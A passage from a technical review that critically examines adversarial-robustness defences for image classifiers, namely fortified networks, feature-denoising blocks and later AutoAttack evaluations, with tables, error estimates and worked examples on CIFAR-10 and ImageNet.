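The formula omits the adversarial reconstruction loss, L_adv. According to the text, however, both the classification loss and the reconstruction loss have adversarial counterparts, and a later passage describes an objective that maps the hidden state of an adversarial example back to that of the original image, which is what L_adv does. The experiments may well have used L_adv even though the formula leaves it out.

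The printed formula omits L_adv, so anyone who implements it as written will build a different method. L_c(ỹ) only pushes an adversarial hidden state to the correct side of the decision boundary, while L_adv also specifies where it should go. In the preprint's MNIST ablation, adding L_adv accounted for 1.23 of the 1.61 points gained from fortification.

### Two hundred steps on CIFAR-10

The main experiment used small convolutional networks, with an autoencoder after every convolutional layer. All the networks went through 200 epochs of PGD adversarial training with the same settings. Lamb and colleagues compared the fortified network with a plain baseline and with a capacity-matched baseline, which had extra layers with as many units as the autoencoders. At a budget of 0.03, the accuracies in per cent were:

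| PGD steps | Plain baseline | Baseline with extra layers | Fortified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| 50 | 31.6 | 32.5 | 42.1 |
| 200 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 41.5 |

This is the best result for fortified layers in any of the three papers. The extra layers alone added about one point, and the autoencoders added another 9.3 to 10.8. Capacity therefore accounts for at most a tenth of the improvement, compared with more than three quarters in the preprint's black-box test on MNIST.

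The numbers are also more believable than the preprint's 81.80% under FGSM at the same budget, since other PGD-trained networks of the time also had accuracies around the low forties.

Lengthening the attack from 7 to 200 steps lowered the fortified network's accuracy by 3.5 points and the matched baseline's by 2.0, so short attacks slightly overstated the fortified network's advantage. But only 0.6 of the 3.5 points were lost in the last 150 steps, so continuing the same attack for thousands more steps is unlikely to close a nine-point gap.

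### Better baselines, smaller gains

Other comparisons gave smaller gains. The next table lists results at a budget of 0.03, in order of the baseline's accuracy. The ICML paper gives no budget for the two residual networks, so 0.03 is an assumption there. The small networks marked A, B and C had slightly different designs, and Lamb and colleagues warn against directly comparing the accuracies of these networks.

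| Network | Added to the baseline | PGD steps | Baseline | Fortified | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, C | Extra layers | 100 | 33.4 | 40.1 | 6.7 |
| Small, A | Extra layers | 7 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 10.8 |
| Small, B | Extra layers | 100 | 35.3 | 39.2 | 3.9 |
| PreActResNet18 | Nothing | 20 | 37.87 | 39.20 | 1.33 |
| Small, ICLR submission | Extra activations | 7 | 38.1 | 43.3 | 5.2 |
| WideResNet28-10 | Nothing | 20 | 43.28 | 44.06 | 0.78 |

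The trend is uneven, but the gains are clearly larger at the weak end. The fifth row complicates the main result. It comes from the ICLR submission, where a baseline with extra activations reached 38.1% under a seven-step attack, nearly four points more than the baseline with extra layers. Against the stronger baseline, the gain was about half as large. The fortified score also differs, so something else about the setup may have changed, but how the extra capacity is used seems to matter a good deal. The ICML paper omits this comparison.

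On two standard residual networks, PreActResNet18 and WideResNet28-10, the total gain was about as large as the 0.8 to 1.2 points that extra layers alone had given network A. The baselines for these two networks had no extra layers, so some of this small gain might come from added capacity.

Fortification could still help a large network. Lamb and colleagues had argued for denoising at several depths, but they gave each residual network only one autoencoder, after its second block. The small networks had one after every convolutional layer. The small gains could be due to the stronger baseline or to having too few autoencoders. Testing WideResNet28-10 with more autoencoders would have helped to decide between these explanations.

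Are the residual-network gains real at all? Each accuracy comes from 10,000 test images, so the standard error from sampling is

√(p(1 − p)/10,000)

or about 0.5 points when p is near 0.4. If the errors in two accuracies are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 0.7 points. The gain of 0.78 is then 1.1 standard errors, and the gain of 1.33 is 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The gain of 10.8 on the small network is about 16.

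This calculation is a little too strict, because both networks were tested on the same images and presumably misclassify many of the same ones. If exactly one of the two networks is right on a fraction d of the images, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(d/10,000). The gain of 0.78 points would pass the threshold if d were below about 16%. Lamb and colleagues didn't publish d, so the WideResNet result may or may not be distinguishable from zero.

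As in the preprint, the adversarial tables omit the spread between training runs. That alone is enough reason not to rely on a difference of 78 images in 10,000.

The baselines were not especially strong either. Two years earlier, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which had no autoencoder, had kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at the slightly larger budget of 8/255. The best fortified network in the paper, a WideResNet, kept only 44.06%. Training details differ, so the comparison does not measure the effect of fortification.

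Overfitting might explain part of the pattern. If adversarial training generalises badly, as the ICML paper assumes, some baselines may have passed their best point before the end of 200 epochs. An autoencoder with noise could then help simply by slowing the overfitting, and stopping the baseline earlier might help as much. The ICML tables also omit accuracy on clean images, which would be useful because a network can gain robustness by giving up clean accuracy.

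### Larger budgets and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Lamb and colleagues also attacked network B at larger budgets, using 100 steps of PGD each time:

| Budget | Baseline with extra layers | Fortified | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 35.3 | 39.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.04 | 24.8 | 28.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.06 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.08 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 11.7 | 12.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 10.2 | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.30 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 1.2 |

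CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that gives every image the same label scores 10% under any attack. Both networks are close to that level at budgets of 0.08 and above, where a one-point advantage has no practical value. The fortified network is ahead in all seven rows, but the rows are not independent evidence because they use the same test images and probably closely related networks.

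In the sweep, the fortified network's accuracy falls to 9.6% at a budget of 0.3, compared with an implausible 80.47% under FGSM in the preprint. One of the preprint's clearest signs of gradient masking is therefore gone, at least for networks trained and tested with PGD.

The widest gap in either 2019 paper is in the ICLR submission, where a Carlini–Wagner attack left the fortified network with 60.58% accuracy and its baseline with 46.16%. This result deserves the least weight because the original attack has no fixed budget and nearly always succeeds if it runs long enough. A remaining accuracy of 60% would mean that the search ran out of steps or hit a cap on distortion.

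If the attack was instead PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss and a budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, it would be weaker than ordinary PGD, because both scores are higher than any of the small networks achieved under ordinary PGD. Either way, the 14-point gap could reflect how hard the fortified network is to optimise against, and a better-tuned attack could remove some of it.

### Checking for gradient masking

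Lamb and colleagues attacked network C in three ways to test whether the autoencoders or their noise were spoiling the attacker's gradients. Each attack used 100 steps and a budget of 0.03.

| Attack on network C | Fortified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal PGD | 40.1 |
| PGD with the noise switched off | 38.2 |
| BPDA, skipping the autoencoders in the backward pass | 67.1 |

The matched baseline scored 33.4% under normal PGD. Lamb and colleagues concluded that the defence remained robust to every alternative attack. That is true of these three attacks, but the BPDA result adds almost no support for the conclusion.

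BPDA computes gradients by swapping a component for a simpler function, and is meant for components whose own gradients are missing or misleading. A fortified layer is an ordinary differentiable network, so backpropagation already gives its exact gradient for a given draw of noise. Replacing that gradient with the gradient of the identity function discards information, which would be expected to weaken the attack, and the attack was 27 points weaker.

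Normal PGD had already shown that the network's robust accuracy was at most 40.1%. BPDA left accuracy at 67.1%, which doesn't tighten that bound. The test was still worth running because BPDA could have pushed accuracy below 40.1%, and its failure to do so is weak evidence for the defence.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows this. Its clean state is (2, 0), the autoencoder projects onto the first axis, and the score is z₁ − 2z₂ − 1.2. An attacker who treats the autoencoder as the identity when computing the gradient gets (1, −2). Moving the state a distance of 1 against that gradient gives about (1.55, 0.89), which the autoencoder projects to (1.55, 0). The score is then 0.35, which is still positive, so the attack fails. A move of the same length using the true gradient lowered the score to −0.2, so the ordinary gradient attack succeeds in this example and BPDA does not.

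Still, the autoencoders must have reacted quite differently to changes in different directions, as a projection does. If they had left hidden states nearly unchanged in every direction, the identity would have approximated them well and BPDA would have worked about as well as PGD. Network C had an autoencoder after every convolutional layer, so the error from treating each one as the identity would build up from one to the next.

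Switching off the noise is the more informative test. It strengthened the attack by 1.9 points, and Lamb and colleagues accepted that the noise had partly obscured the gradients. The advantage over the matched baseline fell from 6.7 points to 4.8, so this simple change to the attack removed more than a quarter of the apparent gain. The other comparisons with small networks have no published noiseless figures, and some of their gains may be overstated for the same reason.

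It is a little surprising that the noise mattered if it was as small as the preprint's, which had a standard deviation of 0.01. Noise that size should hardly change the gradient of a smooth network. A loss that varies sharply over such short distances would explain the difference, and it would also be difficult for PGD to climb.

A stronger test would average the gradient over many draws of the noise at every step. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, which noise can flip. Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 0.1 and the noise gives single measurements a standard deviation of 0.3. One draw has the wrong sign 37% of the time. The average of 25 draws has a standard deviation of 0.06 and the wrong sign only about 5% of the time. In Popovic and colleagues' counterexample, averaging over 25 draws turned a gain of almost ten points into a loss. The noiseless attack partly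 serves the same purpose, but it uses the gradient at one point, while averaging estimates the gradient of the defended network's expected loss.

Random restarts would help when an attack's path leads to a poor local peak, a problem that taking 200 steps instead of 50 does not fix. The PGD formula in the ICML paper starts at the clean image, so repeating the attack would follow almost the same path, apart from the effect of the autoencoders' noise. A random starting point makes the attack stronger, as *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) also notes. If one random start finds an existing adversarial example 70% of the time, and the attempts are independent, five starts all miss it only 0.24% of the time.

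Varying the loss would also help. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. When a network puts almost all its probability on the correct class, this gradient can be so small that it rounds to zero, and the attack stalls. The Carlini–Wagner loss avoids this problem by comparing logits directly. An attacker can also target each of the nine wrong classes in turn, because an untargeted attack may head for one class when another would have been easier to reach.

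Adversarial logit pairing, a close relative of L_adv, is a good example of why such details matter. It trains a network to give similar logits to a clean image and its adversarial version, whereas L_adv compares hidden states after denoising. The ICLR submission included a comparison with a method of this type, but the ICML paper dropped the comparison. By then Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had used a targeted attack, the kind the method was designed to resist, to reduce the accuracy of a network trained this way to 0.6%.

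In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial logit pairing may add some robustness to adversarial training, but much less than its designers had reported. Two variants that need less computation added none and only made adversarial examples harder to find. In the notes with their code, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, they warn that PGD with default settings is not necessarily strong, and that many random restarts matter most when a defence has distorted the loss. Similarly, fortified layers could add some real robustness while part of their measured gain comes from making the attacker's optimisation problem harder.

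Designers who try adaptive attacks often stop too soon. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried such attacks, and found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. By that standard, the three attacks on network C were a reasonable start.

### Which part does the work?

The ICLR submission included an ablation on Fashion-MNIST, using a small fully connected network. Lamb and colleagues varied the position of the autoencoders and the reconstruction losses. Every variant scored between 73.1% and 73.8%, against 72.4% for the baseline. One variant had an autoencoder on the input as well as in the hidden layers.

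With 10,000 test images, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.6 points if their errors are independent, and the variants' scores span 0.7 points. So this experiment gives no good reason to prefer one placement to another, or to think that L_adv adds anything to L_rec. These choices could still matter, because the experiment could not have detected an effect of half a point. But hidden placement and L_adv are the distinctive parts of the method, so some experiment should show that they matter.

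The comparison with the baseline is slightly better, since all the variants beat it, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. But this consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because every comparison uses the same baseline score. If the baseline network happened to train badly and lost a point, every variant would appear to help.

On Fashion-MNIST, under FGSM at a budget of 0.3, the accuracy of the adversarially trained baselines in Lamb and colleagues' tables ranges from 84.6% to 90.7%. Some of this variation comes from deliberate changes, such as a different activation function. But the six-point spread is more than four times the largest gain in the ablation, so a modest improvement in the baseline could erase the autoencoders' advantage.

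On the small CIFAR-10 networks, however, the gain over extra layers reached ten points, which neither sampling error nor capacity can explain. Obscured gradients produced some of this gain, judging by the noiseless attack on network C. The rest could come from the reconstruction losses, the narrow shape of the autoencoders, or the noise, which acts as a regulariser during training.

Noise is a plausible explanation for the improvement. Pezeshki and colleagues had found that it produced most of the benefit in ladder networks when labels were plentiful, and Gu and Rigazio had got much of the effect of their contractive penalty from noise alone. A control network with the same autoencoder layers and noise, but with λ_rec and λ_adv set to zero, would settle the question. The ICML paper describes its matched baseline only as having extra layers with the same number of units.

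Experiments unrelated to attacks provide better evidence for the denoising loss. In one, a recurrent network read ten binary digits and had to decide whether the number of 1s was odd. Lamb and colleagues trained it on 256 of the 1,024 possible sequences. They compared a plain network, one with added attractor layers trained only on the task, and one with the same layers and a denoising loss. Across a hundred runs of each, the network with the denoising loss did best, both on new sequences and on familiar ones with noise added. Since the last two networks had the same layers, the difference in their performance must be due to the loss.

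Two further tasks support this. When the network had to recognise strings from an artificial grammar, the extra layers made it worse unless it was also trained with the denoising loss. When it had to decide whether a string of symbols was symmetric, denoising cut the error by up to 70%. Denoising was less useful for deciding whether a sequence contained more 1s than 0s, and it made no difference on long unseen sequences.

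In these networks, unlike the fortified ones, the denoising loss changed only the weights of the attractor layers, so it could not directly reshape the states it was trying to clean. Lamb and colleagues also switched the noise off for testing. These choices rule out two of the complications in the adversarial experiments, but the tasks were tiny and the disturbances were random. The results are good evidence that denoising hidden states can help a network generalise from few examples, which fits the ICML paper's new argument. An attacker who can differentiate through the denoiser is a much harder test.

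### Replication

No independent replication of the fortified-network results is known. McGill University's *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge* (2019) was an obvious opportunity for one, since it invited people, including students on university courses, to repeat experiments from papers submitted to ICLR that year. The code Lamb and colleagues released accompanies the 2018 preprint. To reproduce the later CIFAR-10 results, another group would have to decide whether to include L_adv and which baseline counts as matched. The choice of baseline alone might change the gain by several points.

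## December 2018 to 2019: Denoising filters inside ImageNet networks

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested the broader idea of cleaning up hidden states on much larger networks and images than Lamb and colleagues had used. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, they put denoising filters between the layers of ImageNet classifiers and trained the whole networks adversarially. Their method has no autoencoder, added noise or reconstruction loss, so it tests whether denoising hidden features helps without training the network to reproduce clean features.

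The idea came from looking at feature maps, the hidden states of convolutional layers. A feature map is a grid with a vector at each location, and each coordinate of the vector is a channel. In an ordinary residual network (one whose blocks add their output to their input), the channels that Xie and colleagues displayed responded mainly to the object in a clean image, but were active across the whole image in the adversarial version. One adversarial perturbation made the network classify a digital clock as a space heater.

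This fits Liao and colleagues' finding that a small error in the pixels grows as it passes through the network. But Xie and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily measure the noise, because adding a denoising block changes the scale of all the features. Their direct evidence of denoising is a set of pictures, and they justify the method by its accuracy.

### Non-local means

Their best filter was non-local means, which comes from image processing. It replaces the vector at each location with a weighted average of the vectors at all locations:

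yᵢ = (1/C(x)) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the vector at location i, f sets the weights and C(x) normalises them. In the version called Gaussian,

f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(θ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)/√d)

where θ and φ are learned linear maps, d is the number of channels, and C(x) is the sum of f over all j. The weights are then a softmax and add up to 1. A location counts for more if its vector matches the one at location i.

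Self-attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind language models, computes its weights in the same way. But it normally averages a third learned version of the vectors, while Xie and colleagues averaged the xⱼ themselves, so that each output channel still corresponds to the same input channel. They also tried a simpler version with f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = xᵢ·xⱼ and C(x) equal to the number of locations. This version has no parameters to learn, but its weights need not add up to 1.

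In a small example with four locations and two channels, θ and φ leave the vectors unchanged. Two locations hold (2, 0), one holds (0, 2), and an attack has changed the last from (2, 0) to (2, 1). For the attacked location, the softmax gives a weight of 0.47 to itself, 0.23 to each (2, 0) location and 0.06 to the (0, 2) location. The weighted average is (1.89, 0.59), so the filter removes about 40% of the false activation in the second channel and only about 6% of the true activation in the first.

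The filter works here because the attack disturbed only one of three similar locations. Averaging 100 locations that hold the same vector plus independent noise cuts the noise to a tenth, but if the attacker shifts all 100 in the same direction, averaging removes none of the shift. A white-box attacker who differentiates through the filter will favour such shared shifts, as far as the pixel budget allows.

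### The rest of the block

The filter's output does not go straight to the next layer. The complete denoising block computes

zᵢ = xᵢ + W yᵢ

W is a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the vector at every location by the same learned matrix. The xᵢ term is a skip connection, which carries the original features past the filter. Xie and colleagues included it because a filter that suppresses noise also suppresses signal, and they relied on training to find a W that balances removing noise against keeping signal.

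The skip connection also carries the noise past the filter. In the example, if W is the identity matrix, the block outputs (3.89, 1.59) at the attacked location. The false activation is larger than before, but it has fallen from 50% to 41% of the true one. Later layers still have to be robust to the perturbation that remains.

### How this differs from a denoising autoencoder

Wiyatno and colleagues described the denoising block as similar in idea to fortified networks, and both methods process hidden states with extra layers that stay in place at test time. But L_adv trains a fortified layer to match a clean target, whereas a denoising block is trained only on the classification loss, so its output need not resemble the clean state.

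Autoencoders and non-local filters also use different information. An autoencoder's weights can store what hidden states usually look like across the training set. A non-local filter learns which locations to compare, but it averages only features from the current image. If an attack has changed most of those features consistently, the filter has few clean features to average, whereas an autoencoder might still detect that they are unusual.

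Xie and colleagues interpreted adversarial logit pairing as denoising the logits, with the clean image's logits as the noise-free reference, whereas their own denoising blocks have no such reference.

### Results on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues added four denoising blocks to ResNet-152, a 152-layer residual network, spacing them from the early layers to the last. They trained it only on adversarial images, made with 30 steps of PGD that could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a 256-level scale. Training even the baseline without the blocks took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

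In training and in white-box testing, the attack was targeted. For each image it drew one of the wrong classes at random and pushed the image towards that class. An image counted as correct if the network still gave it the right label, whatever the target had been. The attacker differentiated through the denoising blocks. These are the accuracies in per cent on the 50,000 validation images:

| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
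|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 62.3 | 52.5 | – | 39.2 |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.3 | 55.7 | 45.5 | 42.6 |
| With four blocks, no 1×1 convolution | – | 52.1 | 36.8 | – |

The blocks added 3.2 points at 10 attack steps and 3.4 at 2,000, so lengthening the attack did not reduce the gain. The attack barely improved between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. With 50,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so sampling error can't explain the gain.

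The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Facebook AI's *New feature-level denoising model improves adversarial robustness* (2019) compared the 55.7% with a previous best of 27.9%, from adversarial logit pairing, a difference of 27.8 points. It left out the 52.5% that the same network reached without denoising blocks, so 24.6 of those points did not come from the filters. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* had reported only 3.9% for its own version of PGD training, which used a different network and a mixture of clean and adversarial images. The quality of the adversarial training evidently mattered far more than the denoising.

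The denoising blocks also improved accuracy on clean images by 3.0 points, almost as much as under attack, which raises further doubt about what they do. Dividing accuracy under the 2,000-step attack by clean accuracy gives 63% for the baseline and 65% for the denoising network, so most of the gain came from classifying more clean images correctly. If feature noise appears only on adversarial images, as Xie and colleagues argued, removing it should not have helped much on clean ones. Perhaps the blocks simply make adversarial training easier, for instance by letting each location use information from the whole image.

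### Controls for size and design

Xie and colleagues ran two controls for the extra layers. In one, they removed the filter from each block and kept the 1×1 convolution and the skip connection. These "null" blocks have the same number of parameters as blocks with a mean, median or dot-product filter. In the other, they added four standard bottleneck residual blocks, which made a 164-layer network.

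Every filter, even a 3×3 mean filter that averages neighbouring locations, beat both controls under white-box attacks of up to 100 steps. Since the filters beat the null blocks, extra parameters are not the main explanation for the gain under this attack. The fortified residual networks had no control for extra parameters.

The filters also needed the 1×1 convolution and the skip connection. Without the convolution, accuracy at 10 steps fell to 52.1%, slightly below that of the network with no blocks. Without the skip connection, training was unstable and the loss never decreased. Lamb and colleagues successfully trained fortified layers, even though these replace the hidden state completely. Their reconstruction losses may have helped by training the autoencoders to preserve clean states, but their networks were also much smaller, and nobody has isolated the reason.

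With ordinary training on clean images, the blocks barely changed accuracy. The baseline scored 78.91%, and all the variants, including the null blocks, came within about 0.2 points of it. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that the blocks help specifically against adversarial noise. The result does rule out that non-local filters make ResNet-152 a better classifier in general, but it doesn't explain the three-point gain on clean images after adversarial training. That gain suggests that the blocks interact with adversarial training in some way.

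### CAAD 2018

The method also won the defence track of the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). The organisers tested each defence against 48 attacks submitted by other entrants, using a secret set of images resembling ImageNet and a perturbation budget of 32. An image counted as correct only if the defence classified it correctly under all 48 attacks. The entry based on denoising blocks scored 50.6% and the runner-up 40.8%. Every other entry scored below 10%.

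A competition compares whole systems, and this one used a different network from the main experiments, with a non-local block after every residual block. To see what the blocks contribute against black-box attacks, Xie and colleagues ran the five best attacks from the 2017 competition on ImageNet, with the same budget and the same all-or-nothing rule:

| Defence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2017 competition | 0.04 |
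| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 43.1 |
| With four null blocks | 44.1 |
| With four local filters (mean, median or bilateral) | 43.6–44.4 |
| With four non-local filters, dot product | 46.2 |
| With four non-local filters, Gaussian | 46.4 |
| With non-local filters after every residual block | 49.5 |

Two of the five attacks almost completely defeated the 2017 winner, Liao and colleagues' pixel denoiser. Local filters did no better than null blocks, so averaging neighbouring locations added no protection against these attacks. Non-local filters scored about two points higher than null blocks. The network in the last row scored 6.4 points above the baseline, but some of that gain may come from the added layers, because no control network had null blocks everywhere.

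Although the winning entry did best in the competition, it was less robust to white-box attack than the ResNet-152 with four blocks. It kept 40.4% accuracy under 100 steps of white-box PGD, five percentage points less than the ResNet-152.

### Why random targets make a weak test

The white-box results all depend on the random targets. Athalye and colleagues had used random targets to measure attacks on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are closely related. Forcing a network to give a particular unrelated answer is harder and more impressive than making it mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman. But they added that, for a defender, resisting untargeted attacks is the harder task, because those attacks succeed with any wrong answer.

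*Adversarial Logit Pairing* cited this advice and used random targets both to test its defence and to train it. Engstrom and colleagues objected to both uses. They argued that a defence that withstands only random targets is weaker than one that withstands untargeted attacks. They also argued that training on targeted attacks does not address the inner part of the min-max problem, because a targeted attack minimises the loss on some other label. Xie and colleagues nevertheless followed the same protocol a few months later.

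Suppose that, for a photograph of a dog, the correct breed's logit is 2 higher than a similar breed's and 10 higher than that of "space heater", and that the perturbation budget lets an attacker narrow any such gap by at most 5. An untargeted attack can easily change the prediction to the similar breed, but an attack targeting "space heater" fails because a gap of at least 5 remains. If 10 of the 999 wrong classes are within reach, a randomly chosen target is one of them about 1% of the time.

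Measuring accuracy makes the test somewhat less lenient than this, because an image misclassified as a similar breed still counts as an error, even when the attack's target was "space heater". But a targeted attack isn't optimised to cause that error and will often miss it. The problem is much worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where each image has only nine wrong classes.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends trying both targeted and untargeted attacks. In theory, an untargeted attack is never harder than a targeted one, but in practice, targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better. This differs from targeting only one random class.

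Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) still used random targets in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, where they compared the denoising network with their own model, which examines an image in up to 16 successive glances. Their model did better, and they defended random targets with the argument about dog breeds. That argument is a good reason not to count every confusion between breeds as a serious failure. But an evaluation could address this by grouping similar classes and letting the attacker aim for any class outside the group, which would leave hundreds of targets available.

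### The untargeted re-evaluation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran the missing untargeted test in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. (They are not the team that attacked the capsule detectors.) They proposed local linearity regularisation (LLR), a defence that penalises a network when its loss departs from a straight-line approximation within the perturbation budget, and compared it with plain adversarial training and the denoising network, all using ResNet-152.

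Their attack raised the largest wrong logit relative to the correct one, whichever class that happened to be. It took 200 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate, and repeated this from 20 random starting points. One success in 20 was enough. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which gives the share of images that a random-target attack moved into the chosen class:

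| Budget and network | Clean | Untargeted attack | Random-target success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, adversarial training | 69.2 | 39.7 | 0.5 |
| 4/255, with denoising | 69.7 | 38.9 | 0.4 |
| 4/255, LLR | 72.7 | 47.0 | 0.4 |
| 16/255, adversarial training | 64.1 | 6.3 | 40.0 |
| 16/255, with denoising | 66.8 | 7.5 | 38.0 |
| 16/255, LLR | 51.2 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

At 4/255, the untargeted attack cut the denoising network's accuracy by more than 30 points, while the random-target attack reached its chosen class on only 0.4% of images. Judged by that success rate, all three networks look almost perfectly robust and nearly identical.

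Qin and colleagues tested the models that Xie and colleagues had published, with perturbations of up to 16/255. The denoising network had kept 42.6% accuracy under 2,000 steps with random targets, but it kept only 7.5% under 200 steps without them. The new attack also used a different loss, a different optimiser and more restarts, so the choice of target may not explain the whole drop. That choice made little difference for adversarial logit pairing, whose accuracy Engstrom and colleagues had reduced to 0.6% with random targets and 0.1% without. But it may have mattered for the denoising network, because training on random targets would have prepared it for the earlier attack, despite that attack's length.

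Qin and colleagues doubted that 16/255 is a sensible budget. In one picture of a bobsled, their attack on the LLR network erased the kerb beside the track and added faint objects to the white background. When the attacker can visibly change the content of a picture and every network scores below 8%, the ranking of the networks means little.

The comparison at 4/255 is more useful, but it does not use Xie and colleagues' own models. Qin and colleagues retrained both networks at this budget with the softplus activation, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU, because their regulariser needs a smooth loss. On CIFAR-10, switching from ReLU to softplus raised one adversarially trained network's accuracy under their strongest attack from 46.9% to 49.8%, a gain about as large as the one Xie and colleagues got from denoising. The filters may help more in a ReLU network than in a softplus one.

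### How much 1,000 images can show

To save computation, Qin and colleagues used only the first 1,000 test images. At 4/255, the denoising network classified eight fewer images correctly than the network without denoising. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 95% range for the effect of denoising is from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 3.5. At 16/255, the denoising network classified 12 more images correctly, with a range from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 3.4.

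Shared errors would narrow those ranges. If the two networks at 4/255 misclassify the same 30% of images even without an attack, and their errors on the rest are independent, the range is −4.4 to 2.8 points. That would barely exclude the 3.2-point gain in the original tests, but not a gain of one or two points. None of these ranges includes variation between training runs.

Accuracy measured on a small sample can mislead. Without any attack, the denoising network scored 65.3% on the full validation set and 66.8% on the first 1,000 images. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reports 64.3% on 1,000 randomly drawn images for what appears to be the same model, so the three figures span 2.5 points.

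Dong and colleagues also ran untargeted white-box attacks, and the denoising network was the most robust of their eight ImageNet models. They attributed this result to PGD training. The comparison did not include a ResNet-152 with the same adversarial training but without the denoising blocks, so the ranking is not evidence that the filters helped.

Even the untargeted scores are upper bounds. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that attacking each wrong class in turn lowered one adversarially trained network's accuracy from 55.3% to 49.8%. They didn't run this attack on ImageNet because attacking all 1,000 classes would have taken up to several days on 50 GPUs. AutoAttack later included targeted attacks on several classes.

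### What carries over to autoencoders

Averaging hidden features can improve an adversarially trained network's score against the kind of attack it trained on, and the comparison with null blocks shows that added size does not explain all of the improvement. Against untargeted attacks, any benefit is too small for the published tests to detect. The fortified residual networks had gained only about a point, so neither of these two quite different ways of denoising hidden states has shown a large gain on a big network. LLR, which changes only the training loss, beat the denoising network by 8.1 points at 4/255. These results make it less likely that feature noise is the main reason large networks are not more robust.

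None of this work tests L_rec or L_adv. A filter that learns only from the classification loss can fail because it has no clean target, which a fortified layer supplies. An autoencoder trained on shifts that affect similar locations equally might also correct them, which a filter can't do. But an autoencoder has many more weights that an attack could exploit. Comparing the two would require training three copies of a large network on untargeted examples, one with autoencoders, one with filters and one with null blocks.

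## 2020 to 2026: Hidden-layer denoising under standard and adaptive attacks

In most of the tests described so far, the designers of a defence also chose the attack used to test it. Xie and colleagues used random targets and Lamb and colleagues used plain PGD, which left doubts about whether their defences would withstand stronger attacks. In 2020 two groups made more rigorous testing possible. One published a fixed set of attacks that anyone can run on any classifier, and the other showed how to design an attack for a particular defence.

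Nobody appears to have published tests of a fortified network under either standard or adaptive attacks. The closest evidence comes from other methods that correct hidden features, several of which have now been tested against the standard attacks.

### AutoAttack

PGD often fails because of its settings. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss in particular.

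Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged. After each halving, it returns to the best point it has found. The user chooses only the number of steps.

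Cross-entropy can stall an attack on a very confident network, and multiplying every logit by 1,000 makes a network that confident without changing any of its predictions. Croce and Hein therefore divided one difference between logits by another:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the first belonging to the correct class, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and multiplying all three logits by 1,000 does not change it. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a targeted version of the new loss.

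AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted version of the new loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, with the same nine targets.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's outputs but no gradients, and may query the network 5,000 times.

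The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, so the combined accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that had no random parts. It found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of them. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. They also tested nine networks with random parts, using a modified version, and seven of those lost more than 10 points. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031:

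| Defence | Reported accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with additional data | 62.5 | 59.5 |
| LLR | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8 | 26.3 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 18.5 |

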